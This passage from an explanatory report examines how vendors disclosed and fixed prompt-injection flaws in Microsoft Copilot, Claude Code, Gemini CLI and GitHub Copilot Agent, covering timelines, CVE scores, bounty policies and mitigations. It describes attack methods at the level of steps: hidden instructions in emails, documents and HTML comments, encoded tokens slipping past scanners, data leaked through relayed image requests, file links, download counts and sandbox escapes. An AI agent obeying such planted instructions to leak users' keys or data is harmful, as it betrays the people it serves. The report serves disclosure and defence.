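Other errors are harder to trace. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a security firm's automatically generated briefing, gives the flaw a score of 9.5, which matches neither official score. The briefing also lists EchoLeak's CVE number next to SearchLeak's, so the software may have mixed up the two flaws. The headline of Okemwa (2026), *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing*, reports a theft by attackers, but the only known use of SearchLeak was Varonis's demonstration.

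Automated trackers can also list a page as an exploit when it only mentions the flaw. CVEFeed lists one public exploit for SearchLeak on GitHub, but the entry links to an archive of Chinese technology news digests that mentions the CVE number. Counts of public exploits, including the six CVEFeed lists for EchoLeak, therefore need checking.

### What timelines reveal

Without a report date for SearchLeak, outsiders can't work out how long Microsoft took to fix it. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) does give one for another one-click attack, which worked on Copilot Personal, the free consumer version. According to that disclosure, Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft in December 2025 and the patches came on 18 August 2026, about eight months later. Microsoft published its record of the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on the day of the patches and left out the report date, so to someone who reads only the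 record, Microsoft appears to have fixed the flaw in a day.

Varonis's post also omits two of the three people credited in Microsoft's record, Anshuman Goel of Microsoft and Spandan Pokhrel, whose employer the record doesn't give. The third is Lior Adar of Varonis. If Goel or Pokhrel found the flaw independently, more people knew about it during those eight months than Varonis's account suggests, and an attacker could have found it too. There may also have been earlier repairs, because Kantra (2026), in *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data*, calls the August change a "final fix", although neither Microsoft nor Varonis describes a previous one.

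Johann Rehberger gives the fullest timeline in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, which describes a set of Copilot attacks he presented at the DEF CON security conference in Singapore in 2026. In his main demonstration, the victim opens a shared Word document that contains hidden instructions and types "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot looks up an email and displays a preview of a web page. To show the page, the browser requests a font from Rehberger's server, and the font's address contains the text of the email.

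Rehberger reported the attack on 16 October 2025. Microsoft opened a case two days later and confirmed on 12 November that it could reproduce the attack. A week later, Rehberger sent a stronger version, in which the instructions stayed in Copilot's long-term memory and affected later conversations. Microsoft paid him a bounty on 17 December, was rolling out a fix by 25 February 2026, and closed the case on 5 March.

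The process took 140 days, 113 of them after Microsoft had reproduced the attack. Most of the delay therefore can't be explained by the time it took to reach the right teams at Microsoft, which Aim's cofounder gave as part of the reason for the EchoLeak delay. The rollout lasted at least eight days, during which some customers may have had the fix before others. The dates don't show whether the repair was difficult, whether the stronger version made it bigger or whether Microsoft had other priorities.

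Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's record, shows that Microsoft reserved the number on 21 January and published the record on 19 March, two weeks after the fix. The January date lends some support to Varonis's timeline, because CoSnitch's number is only two higher and Microsoft probably reserved it at about the same time, seven months before publishing its record. However, a CNA can reserve numbers in bulk and decide later what to use them for.

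The record contains none of Rehberger's other dates. Its description is stock text that Microsoft also used for SearchLeak and in *CVE-2026-42827* (2026), the record of another Copilot flaw, from May. Rehberger had filed five reports, and Microsoft told him that it had fixed the memory attacks in December, three months before it closed the main case. As with EchoLeak, the record doesn't show how many of the reports its one CVE number covers.

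Rehberger also includes a kind of vendor reply that doesn't appear in advisories. Shortly before his talk, he retried an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, which kept blocking his file. Microsoft told him it had reproduced the attack some months earlier but no longer could. His best guess is that Microsoft had added filters, but he doesn't know which change stopped the attack.

His account also suggests that Microsoft may have scored the main attack too low. Microsoft gave it 5.3, lower than SearchLeak, because it rated the attack's complexity as high, which changes one value in the formula from 0.77 to 0.44. The rest of the base vector is the same as SearchLeak's. But Rehberger writes that Copilot opened the preview "reliably" once he had added a line asking for it. If so, "low" would have been the better rating for complexity, and the score would have been 6.5. Microsoft may have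 known of conditions that made the attack fail for other users, but it published no explanation.

### What finders stand to gain

A security firm that finds a flaw in Copilot can use the publicity to sell products. Varonis offers a product demonstration, a free data risk assessment and a free trial below the text of its CoSnitch post. In the post, it recommends that companies review what Copilot can reach and check whether their monitoring would detect unusual access, and it warns that "most tools have a blind spot here". The advice is reasonable, but it describes a problem that Varonis sells products to solve.

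The commercial motive probably affects emphasis more than the basic facts. Microsoft confirmed both SearchLeak and CoSnitch, and a firm that invented a flaw in such a well-known product would soon be found out. Exaggerating a real flaw is less risky. Varonis claims that instructions planted in Copilot's memory persist "forever", then adds that the user can delete them in the settings. It sums up CoSnitch as "three vulnerabilities, one click", but in its demonstration of the memory attack, the victim asks Copilot to summarise a web page prepared by the attacker rather than clicking a link.

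The test conditions were favourable to the attack too. Varonis's test user had connected a Gmail account to Copilot, and the inbox contained a message with a password in plain text. This is plausible, since people do email passwords to each other. But the attack couldn't steal Gmail messages from someone who had never connected Gmail, and Varonis doesn't estimate how many Copilot users have connected other accounts. A demonstration like this shows that a theft is possible, but it is poor evidence of how many people were at risk.

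Varonis also emphasizes how it found the flaw, using a method it calls "meta-hacking" and describes as novel. The researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself. Copilot's refusals contained technical details, including a setting that Microsoft had not documented, and when the researchers put that setting in a link, the prompt ran. Because they tested the setting, the result doesn't depend on whether Copilot's explanations were accurate. But Rehberger had done something similar by October 2025, before Varonis reported CoSnitch. He asked Copilot to write a page using every method it could generate for loading something from an outside server, and one of them got past Microsoft's restrictions. The other parts of CoSnitch also have precedents. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes the memory attack as "not exactly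 novel", since it relies on ordinary prompt injection.

Taler is more candid about SearchLeak. He says that security engineers have known about forged server requests for over a decade, that race conditions of this kind are well documented, and that only the way a link becomes an instruction is new. When Microsoft gives several flaws the same title and description, a name like "SearchLeak" is also easier to remember than a number and less likely to cause confusion.

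Independent researchers have their own incentives. Rehberger received a bounty and gave a conference talk, and "Copirate" is a brand name just as "CoSnitch" is. Still, he includes details that weaken his story, such as his uncertainty about whether the two flaws he found in consumer Copilot ever existed at the same time. An attacker would have needed both at once to keep stealing data. An admission like this is a good sign because the author gains nothing from it.

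### A dispute over who was affected

Varonis and Microsoft differ on whom CoSnitch put at risk. Varonis opens its post by claiming that the attack takes data "from enterprises". Microsoft stated that enterprise customers were unaffected, according to ThreatCluster's security news summary *CoSnitch Attack Exposes Microsoft Copilot Vulnerabilities*.

Microsoft has the better case about which product is affected. Its record lists only "Copilot Web", and Varonis identifies the target as Copilot Personal and shows no attack on the enterprise version. Varonis argues that company data could still be exposed, because an employee may use the free Copilot at work and connect it to an account that contains company files. An attacker could then reach those files even if the employer has never bought Copilot. That is plausible, but Varonis gives no example of it happening.

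Both statements can be true, since Microsoft is referring to customers of its enterprise product and Varonis to anyone whose business data passes through the consumer one. An administrator might conclude that there is nothing to check after reading only Microsoft's statement, or examine the wrong product after reading only Varonis's introduction. The employer has to find out for itself whether any staff had connected work accounts to the free version before 18 August.

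The record lists CoSnitch as "Information Disclosure", but Microsoft scores it 8.8, with a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The memory attack explains the loss of integrity, since it lets an attacker change what Copilot tells the user. Nothing in Varonis's post suggests that an attacker could make Copilot unavailable. With no loss of availability, the scoring formula gives 8.1.

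### What a report needs

How easily a vendor can reproduce an attack depends on what the finder reports. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that their forms differ widely in how much information they collect. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has 7 fields, 4 of them required. The form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53, and CISA's has between 28 and 45. Three of the systems accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations.

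The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act on. For example, a report that "Claude did this" could refer to dozens of different set-ups, because Anthropic's Claude comes in several model families and versions, with modes such as extended thinking, and people reach it through a website, their own programs or products such as Cursor. Longpre and colleagues' form, FLARE-AI, has only 6 compulsory fields, asks further questions depending on the answers and can send one report to several organisations.

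Copilot has the same problem on a larger scale. Rehberger notes that Microsoft has more than 80 products with that name. He also found that the list of permitted servers varied depending on where Copilot was running, such as Word Online, Excel Online or SharePoint, so a route for sending data out could be open in one and closed in another. He therefore specifies that he tried the main attack in Excel and in the desktop and online versions of Word.

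To repeat an attack on an assistant, someone would need to know:

- the product, the place where it was running and, if possible, the model version
- the date of the test
- the attacker's text and how it reached the assistant
- the state of the victim's account, including connected apps and stored memories
- what the victim did
- what came out, and in how many attempts out of how many

All three write-ups cover the attacker's text, the route and what the victim has to do well, but they leave out other items on this list. Taler and Varonis don't give the model version or the date of their tests. This is partly excusable, because a hosted assistant may not show users which version is running, and the private reports to Microsoft may have contained more. None of the three gives an attack success rate, so an outsider who tries the link or document today and sees it fail has no earlier figure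 to compare that result with.

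## Flaws that get no advisory

A vendor may publish nothing about a flaw even when a report contains everything needed to reproduce it. By April 2026, Anthropic, Google and GitHub had each paid for a report of the same kind of attack on their coding agents, but none had published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. The public account came from Aonan Guan, the security engineer who found the attack.

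### Comment and Control

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, whose Actions service runs jobs automatically in response to events such as an outsider filing an issue (a bug report or request) or opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Some projects use an AI agent for these jobs. The agent reads what the outsider wrote, and it runs on a computer that holds the project's secrets, such as the key to its paid model account and a token that gives access to the code.

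Guan (2026), in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli Github*, named the attack after "command and control", the usual term for the servers attackers use to direct hacked computers. His attack needed no such server because GitHub carried both the instructions in and the secrets out.

Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. The tool copied the title of each pull request straight into its prompt. Guan wrote a title that instructed Claude to run a harmless command, and Claude posted the output under the pull request as a "security finding". He reported this through HackerOne in October 2025. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked whether the same trick could be used to steal anything more sensitive. Guan showed that it could be used to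 steal the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token.

Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the idea on other vendors' agents. One was Google's Gemini CLI Action, which helps projects handle issues. The researchers filed an issue and added comments, including a passage made to look like a section of trusted content. Gemini then posted its own key in a public comment.

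Copilot Agent, GitHub's product, writes code for issues that a developer assigns to it. It was harder to attack because GitHub had added three defences around the model:

- A filter removed secrets from the environment in which Copilot ran its commands. Other programs on the same machine still held them, and Copilot could inspect those programs.
- A scanner checked Copilot's changes for anything that looked like a token. The researchers had Copilot encode the tokens first, so the scanner did not recognise them.
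- A firewall blocked connections to unapproved servers. It had to allow GitHub itself, so Copilot saved the stolen data in a file and submitted the file as part of a pull request.

The instructions for Copilot were in an HTML comment, which GitHub hides from human readers but passes to the agent. A developer still had to assign the issue to Copilot. The other two agents could start work as soon as the outsider's text arrived.

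Not every project that used these tools was exposed. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs triggered from an outsider's copy of the code, so the attack through a pull request's title works only against projects that have chosen a less strict setting. Guan writes that such projects exist but doesn't estimate how many.

The vendors' replies differed more than the attacks did:

| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | Copilot Agent |
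|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Classification | Critical, 9.4 out of 10, but the tool is "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Accepted by Google's bounty programme | "Informative" at first, then a known architectural limitation |
| Change | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the prompt | None announced; GitHub was "exploring ways" to restrict access |
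| CVE or advisory when Guan published | None | None | None |

GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it had been unable to reproduce. Guan replied with parts of Copilot's code, including the filter, as proof that GitHub had meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026, but still described the weakness as a consequence of the current design.

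SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* later added Guan's comments on the other two remedies. Google's new instructions left Gemini with the same tools as before. Anthropic had blocked a command that lists running programs, but Guan expected the attack to work again with different wording, though he hadn't attempted a full bypass.

His prediction soon became more plausible when Microsoft found that another Anthropic product, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could leak a project's Anthropic key through the tool it uses to read files. Anthropic had isolated the commands Claude runs but not this tool, which could open a system file that contains the program's secrets. In April, Guan had named the same kind of file as a way around Anthropic's block. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April, and Anthropic blocked access to several such files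 on 5 May, in Claude Code version 2.1.128. The finding showed that blocking one command does little if another tool can read the same data, though it wasn't a test of Claude Code Security Review.

Microsoft's post contains no CVE number, but it gives the repaired version and both dates, so users can at least compare that version with their own. Microsoft, a rival vendor, found the flaw and published the information that customers would normally look for in an advisory.

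### Which notices followed

Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI on 24 April, nine days after Guan's post. The full text, GitHub's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two problems. The first was that when Gemini CLI ran in an automated job, it trusted the folder it was working in and loaded settings from it, so an outsider could run code on the project's machine by including a malicious settings file in a pull request. The second was that in a mode called "yolo", Gemini ignored a project's restrictions on which commands it could run, so instructions hidden in an issue could make it run any command.

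The second problem is similar to Comment and Control because it affects the same Google product and an attacker can use the same entry route. But Google credits Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security in its advisory, and doesn't mention Guan's team or the leaked key. The advisory therefore doesn't seem to be a late one for Guan's finding, although the new version gives projects a better defence against it. Anthropic and GitHub don't seem to have issued advisories for the parts of his research that concern their products.

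Google's advisory is much more useful to customers than the Copilot advisories. It names the fixed versions, 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and 0.1.22 of the GitHub Action, and explains that the Action fetches the latest Gemini CLI unless the project specifies a version. It tells users to review their jobs, with separate advice for jobs that handle trusted material and jobs that handle untrusted material. It also warns that some jobs may stop working after the update.

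The CVE record came two months later. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), Google reserved the number on 17 June and published the record on 24 June, with the maximum score of 10. The description covers the malicious settings file but not the ignored restriction on commands, so a security team that reads only the CVE record would miss the problem that involves prompt injection.

Anthropic was quicker with a flaw in Claude Code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) dates the advisory to 17 June 2026, and MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official CVE record, followed on 23 June. Claude Code normally asks for permission before it opens a web page, but Anthropic had exempted every page on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models. An attacker who got instructions into Claude's context could make it request files from the attacker's pages there. Hugging Face counts each request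 as a download, so the attacker could encode stolen data in the pattern of requests and read it from the download counts.

The record includes how the data got out, what the attacker needed beforehand and which versions were affected, from 0.2.54 up to but not including 2.1.163. It omits working attack text, the date of the report and the finder's name, but users can still use it to decide whether to update.

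Anthropic published an advisory for a Claude Code flaw scored 6.0 but not for Guan's finding in Claude Code Security Review, which it had rated 9.4, so severity doesn't explain the difference. Nor can the reason be that Claude Code Security Review is a hosted service with no old versions in use, because projects can choose which version to run. A better explanation is that the Claude Code flaw broke a protection Anthropic had promised. Claude Code's permission check was supposed to control access to websites and failed, as did Gemini CLI's restriction on commands. Anthropic had never promised that Claude Code Security Review would resist prompt injection, so it could treat Guan's attack as a misuse of the tool. This explanation doesn't fit Copilot Agent, because GitHub had built a filter to protect the secrets and Guan got past it.

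A vendor may not publish an advisory even when a security control it promised fails. Claude Code's network sandbox is supposed to block connections to servers the user hasn't approved. SecurityWeek reports that a different researcher found a way through it, which received the number CVE-2025-66479, and that Guan later found another. According to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, Anthropic said it had found and fixed the second flaw before Guan reported it, in a public code change on 27 March 2026, and had included the fix in version 2.1.88 four days later. Anthropic reportedly assigned no CVE number and didn't mention the flaw in the release notes.

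If Anthropic's account is right, Guan's report didn't prompt the fix, and the company owed him less credit than the word "silent" suggests. But users were still no better informed. A public code change helps people who read the code and understand what it means for security, a group that includes some attackers but not most Claude Code users.

### What vendors' policies accept

Guan had somewhere to send his reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how common it is for AI companies to provide a way to report flaws. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. For each company they searched bounty platforms, the web, the company's own site and a collection of security.txt files, which websites use to publish security contacts.

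They found policies for 168 companies, although some consisted of an email address and a few lines of text. The other 96 of the 264 companies (36%) had no public channel for reports. About 40% of all the companies offered bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 21 companies gave only a contact. Companies that make AI models had the lowest share without a channel, at 8%, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

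Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. That is 18% of all 264, or 29% of the 168 with a policy. The researchers collected 140 statements about particular types of AI flaw from these policies and recorded whether the company accepted reports of each type. This selection shows the range:

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
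| Failure of authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to break its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The 71% for prompt injection means that 10 of the 14 statements about it were favourable, not that 71% of AI vendors accept such reports. At least 250 of the 264 companies had no explicit position on prompt injection. The small numbers also make the percentages unstable, since one more company that accepted hallucination reports would raise that share from 14% to 25%.

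Vendors were most willing to accept flaws that their policies defined by result, such as unauthorised access or damage to a system. Of 32 statements about such results, 29 were favourable. A finder who reports "I stole another customer's data" therefore has a better chance of acceptance than one who reports "I injected a prompt", even if the attack is the same. This may be why Anthropic asked Guan whether he could steal credentials.

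Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. The 46 "proactive" companies explain how to report AI flaws. Nine of these, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, are active supporters that publish detailed guidance. Another 29 add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, send at least some AI issues to a separate channel that pays nothing. The 115 "silent" companies have policies that don't mention AI. The remaining 103 are "restrictive", of which seven refuse AI reports and 96 have no reporting channel. The totals are slightly inconsistent, because the 46 proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports make 53, more than the 48 that supposedly mention AI.

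A policy that doesn't mention AI can still cover an AI flaw under its general terms. The study puts Cursor in the silent profile, yet Cursor has fixed prompt injection flaws and published advisories for them. Anthropic and Google, which the study classes as active supporters, published nothing about Guan's findings. The study measures whether a company accepts reports, which doesn't reliably predict whether it will tell customers about them.

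The policies also list reasons for rejecting reports. Eight companies cited a lack of demonstrable impact, and seven said that the behaviour was expected of a model. Five cited results that nobody could reproduce reliably, four considered the risk low, and two said that a direct fix was impossible. These reasons are stronger for a chatbot's false answer than for a stolen key, because anyone can check whether a stolen key works and the project's owner can cancel it.

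### Reasons for publishing nothing

None of the three vendors answered Lyons's questions about Comment and Control, so the only evidence of their reasons for not publishing an advisory is their replies to Guan and what vendors have said about other flaws. A good reason should justify the lack of an advisory to customers who still run an old version and to those who need to find out whether someone has already attacked them.

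GitHub called the weakness in Copilot Agent a known limitation, but a developer who assigned an outsider's issue to Copilot had little reason to suspect it. Copilot Agent runs on GitHub's own computers, so users couldn't be running an outdated version. But GitHub hadn't announced a fix, so they had to protect themselves. Guan advises them to check issues they have already assigned to Copilot for hidden comments. GitHub's normal view of an issue doesn't display these comments, and developers who hadn't read his post wouldn't know to look for them.

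Anthropic's position was closer to saying that the tool worked as intended. Its documentation now warns against using Claude Code Security Review on untrusted pull requests, and recommends a GitHub setting that makes outsiders wait for approval. This is good advice, and more specific than anything in Microsoft's EchoLeak advisory. It reaches people who are about to install the tool, but developers who installed it before the change would see it only if they happened to reread the documentation.

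Guan told Lyons that he was certain some users had pinned a vulnerable version of the tool, which means they had told GitHub to keep using that version. Pinning is a sensible precaution against unexpected changes, but it also blocks fixes. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that without a CVE number, vulnerability scanners can't flag a flaw and security teams have nothing to track.

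The documentation doesn't help much with past attacks either. An attacker could change the malicious title back to something like "fix typo", close the pull request and delete the comment containing the secrets. A project that knew about the attack could replace its keys as a precaution and check its logs, where the stolen secrets could also appear, but a warning about future use gives maintainers no reason to do either.

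A vendor may also change its mind about what counts as a flaw. The security firm PromptArmor reported that hidden text in a document could make Notion AI, the assistant in the note-taking app Notion, send out a user's data in an image URL. Notion's bug bounty programme closed the report as "not applicable". Notion fixed the problem after PromptArmor published its account in January 2026. If PromptArmor had accepted the first decision, customers would have had no notice and probably no fix.

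Vendors of hosted services often argue that customers have nothing to do, and it is true that customers have no old versions to update. In January 2026, Varonis published Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that started with one click on a link, as the later CoSnitch attack did. Varonis reported Reprompt without a CVE number, while Microsoft published a record for CoSnitch in August. Customers had no update to install in either case, so the lack of an update can't fully explain why the two were treated differently.

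As with EchoLeak, customers may still need to investigate what happened before the flaw was fixed. Zack Korman's August 2025 report on Copilot's audit log is a clear example. Companies use this log to see which files employees have opened, including through Copilot. Korman found that if he asked Copilot to summarise a file without linking to it, the log could lack an entry for the file. This required no hacking, so employees could have caused the same gaps by accident. Microsoft fixed the flaw but issued no CVE number because it rated the flaw below its "critical" threshold.

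A repair like this fixes future log entries but can't restore the missing ones. A company that had used the log to investigate a departing employee, or to show a regulator who had read a patient's file, might have reached the wrong conclusion. It needed to know which dates the log was unreliable for, even though it had no update to install.

The remaining argument against an advisory is that details help attackers, as Microsoft wrote when it proposed coordinated disclosure in 2010. This argument is strongest before the vendor has a fix, and it still has some force afterwards, because a notice can alert attackers to a flaw that remains in older versions some users have pinned. But Microsoft reports that people were already trying prompt injection in public projects that use AI agents from several vendors. Silence about the method therefore protects pinned users less than it would if the method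 were new, and it gives them no reason to update.

A notice doesn't have to include the attack text. Anthropic's notice about the Hugging Face flaw lists the versions and the route the data took, which is enough for a user who wants to update. Customers looking for past attacks need somewhat more detail, as they did after EchoLeak, and that detail might help an attacker a little. Once most users have the fix, the benefit to customers seems clearly greater than that risk.

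### Bounty terms and coordinators

A bounty programme can also keep a flaw from the public. Its terms may forbid the finder from publishing the details at all, or until the vendor agrees. Unless the terms set a deadline after which the finder may publish, the vendor can block publication even after it has repaired the flaw. A finder whose report the vendor rejects may end up with no payment and no permission to warn anyone.

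People who find flaws can't always learn the disclosure terms in advance. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 56% of the policies that mentioned AI and 50% of those that didn't had a section on disclosure. Ten companies ran private programmes that only invited researchers could see.

Guan still published after collecting all three bounties. His case may not be typical, because the public hears only from finders who are free to publish and choose to. Nobody outside the vendors can count the flaws that vendors paid for and fixed but finders never made public.

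If a vendor won't publish, a finder can take the case to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which publishes its own numbered vulnerability notes (for example, VU#383552) and can assign CVE numbers. Its usual policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor has a remedy. A finder who has already accepted a bounty with a confidentiality clause may not be able to do this, so it is safer to read the terms before sending the report.

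CERT/CC, as a coordinator, has no product to sell or bounty to protect, which gives its notes an advantage over the finder's own post. But it can't search a vendor's logs or see when a hosted service changed, so customers still depend on the vendor to tell them when they were exposed and to share any evidence of theft.

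## What a mitigation changes inside an AI assistant

In response to a report, a vendor can change the assistant at several points between where the attacker's text enters and where the victim's data leaves. Advisories rarely say which point the vendor chose, although the choice largely determines how long the fix will last. Some changes enforce a fixed rule. For example, a program with no network connection can't send data over the network, whatever instructions an email contains. Other changes only make the model less likely to follow those instructions.

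The table lists the defences in the order in which Anna's hostile email, and then her firm's data, would meet them.

| Defence | Works by | What a variant has to do | What an outsider can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Probability | Use wording the filter doesn't recognise | Whether the hostile text affects the answer, but not why |
| System prompt | Probability | Pass for something the user or vendor wants | The new wording, if the code is public |
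| Model training | Probability | Use a situation unlike the training examples | A new model version, if the vendor announces it |
| Tool permissions | Fixed rule | Reach the same data with another tool | Settings, and error messages from blocked tools |
| User confirmation | Fixed rule for the question, probability for the answer | Use an exempt action, or make a harmful one look routine | The question on the screen |
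| Output cleaning | Fixed rule | Use a format the rule misses, or act before it runs | The code of the answer, in the browser |
| Connection limits | Fixed rule | Go through a permitted server, or start the request elsewhere | The browser's list of permitted servers, and requests that reach the tester's own server |

### Defences that change the odds

In EchoLeak, Aim Labs got past Copilot's input filter, a classifier meant to block what Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA). Filtering is hard because office email is full of ordinary instructions such as "Please send me the latest figures," and blocking them all would make Copilot useless for email. Aim exploited this by addressing its instructions to the human recipient. The same weakness appeared in ReLeak, a set of attacks on Copilot published in December 2026. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot didn't carry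 out direct orders in an email, but it could still act on instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

Even a very good filter gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. Suppose it catches 99% of hostile emails, and an attacker writes 100 versions. If each version has an independent chance of getting through, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

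A real attacker may do better, because anyone with a Copilot account can test versions of an attack on it and send the victim only one that works. Testing is also getting easier. ReLeak used AI agents to write and test the hostile prompts.

The system prompt is text that the vendor places ahead of every conversation, for example to tell the model to summarise emails rather than follow instructions in them. Google responded to Comment and Control, the attack on coding agents, by changing this text. A vendor can make such a change within hours, but the model receives the new instructions in the same sequence of tokens as the attacker's text. The researchers had already fooled Gemini with a comment that looked like trusted content, and a more convincing one might still work after the change.

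A vendor can also change the model itself by training it on many examples of hostile text in emails and web pages until it usually ignores such text. The trained model can resist wordings that nobody listed in advance. But the vendor can't train it to ignore every instruction in a document, since a user who asks for help with a set-up guide wants the assistant to follow the guide. The model has to infer from context which instructions to follow, and it will sometimes get this wrong. The vendor also has to repeat the training for each new model, so a new model can be more or less resistant than the one it replaces.

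### Limits on what the assistant may do

Restricting an assistant's tool permissions takes an ability away from it. According to SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails*, Copilot and most similar products can't submit web forms or send emails in response to instructions in a hostile document. This restriction seems to have worked, but attackers turned to formatting instead and hid the stolen data in the address of a picture or link, which Copilot was still allowed to write.

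Permissions can also limit what the assistant reads. Copilot is supposed to open only files that the user may open, but People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports that old sharing settings, public links and oversized groups often give employees more access than anyone intended. Copilot has also summarised confidential emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite policies that should have prevented it. Microsoft has acknowledged the problem and says it has fixed it. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to "a game of Whac-a-Mole" and recommends that companies concentrate on detecting misuse and reacting fast. He has an interest in that advice because his firm works in this field, but Anthropic had a similar experience when it blocked one command but a file-reading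 tool in a related product could reach the same kind of secret.

User confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the assistant takes it. It is the easiest defence for an outsider to see, and it would have stopped the resignation email in OpenAI's test if the user had read the question before clicking. But people who approve dozens of harmless actions a day tend to stop reading, so vendors exempt actions that seem safe, and attackers look for those exemptions. Anthropic had exempted Hugging Face pages from Claude Code's permission check, so an attacker could leak data through download counts. None of the ReLeak attacks required the victim's approval, presumably because Microsoft didn't regard showing a picture, saving a document or running a calculation as risky.

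### Limits on what leaves

Output cleaning changes the model's answer before it can do harm, for example by removing links or turning web code into plain text. The rule applies to the link itself, so it doesn't matter how the attacker got the model to write it. But the rule has to cover every format that the browser accepts, and it has to run in time. Microsoft's link filter missed a format in EchoLeak, and its safeguard in SearchLeak ran too late.

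A cleaning rule that misses a format will miss it every time until an engineer adds that format to the rule. A tester can then check that the rule catches it consistently. Engineers can't fix an input filter in this way, because no list of hostile sentences is complete.

The last defence limits where the browser or the vendor's servers may connect. In the browser, this is the content security policy, which the vendor's server sends with the page, so anyone can read it with the browser's developer tools. This policy failed in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak because a permitted Microsoft server passed the request on. SoylentNews describes Copilot as having blanket permission to contact Microsoft's domains. This is convenient because Microsoft's products all work together, but any Microsoft service that fetches outside addresses on request can then serve as a relay.

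The browser's list also has no effect on requests made outside the browser. If Copilot writes a file and a server opens a link in it, the request never passes through the user's browser. Two of the three ReLeak attacks got around the list this way.

### ReLeak

Cato AI Labs published its findings on 3 December 2026 in the post *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026). The team had also found EchoLeak, while still called Aim Labs. Cato Networks, a network security company, bought Aim Labs' parent firm, Aim Security, in September 2025.

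All three attacks start like EchoLeak, with an email whose hidden instructions get past the injection filter and make Copilot look up confidential information. They differ only in how that information gets out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes each method and gives its CVE number.

One attack (CVE-2026-124115) sends data out through a picture request relayed by a Microsoft service. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico both name Bing as the relay, which would make the route the same as SearchLeak's, while *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) names Teams, the relay used in EchoLeak. Either way, Microsoft had already dealt with an attack that used the same relay.

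In another attack (CVE-2026-124132), Copilot creates a file containing a link whose address includes the stolen information. Once the file is saved to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's storage services, automatic background processes follow the link, which sends the information to the attacker. This can happen after the employee has closed the chat. The researchers made the attack work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, which suggests that the weakness was in how stored files are handled generally rather than in one program. Cleaning the chat answer would not have stopped the attack, because the link was in the file.

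The remaining attack (CVE-2026-78501) uses Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short Python programs for tasks such as analysing a spreadsheet. These programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, blocked outgoing network traffic. The researchers found ways around the block, so a program written by Copilot could send the information to the attacker's server without a picture or relay. Microsoft rated this flaw 8.6 out of 10.

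Another firm reported an escape from a Copilot sandbox that summer. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) describes an attack that starts when a user asks about a malicious document. The attacker gets a live channel into the chat, reads Copilot's answers and decides what to ask next. Limiting how much data fits into a single web address would do little against this attack, because the attacker can keep asking.

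Cato reported the three flaws to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, according to Punto Informatico. Microsoft patched the code interpreter on 17 September, the document route on 11 November and the picture route, the most familiar of the three, on 15 November. The code interpreter fix therefore took about four to seven weeks, and the other two took about 12 to 16 weeks.

The separate dates also suggest that each patch closed one exit route and left the common entry route open. If the September patch had stopped Copilot from following instructions in emails, the other two attacks would have stopped working as well. They apparently didn't, since Microsoft patched them eight weeks later. During those eight weeks, an attacker who lost the code interpreter could have switched to a document or a picture, because each exit route worked without the others.

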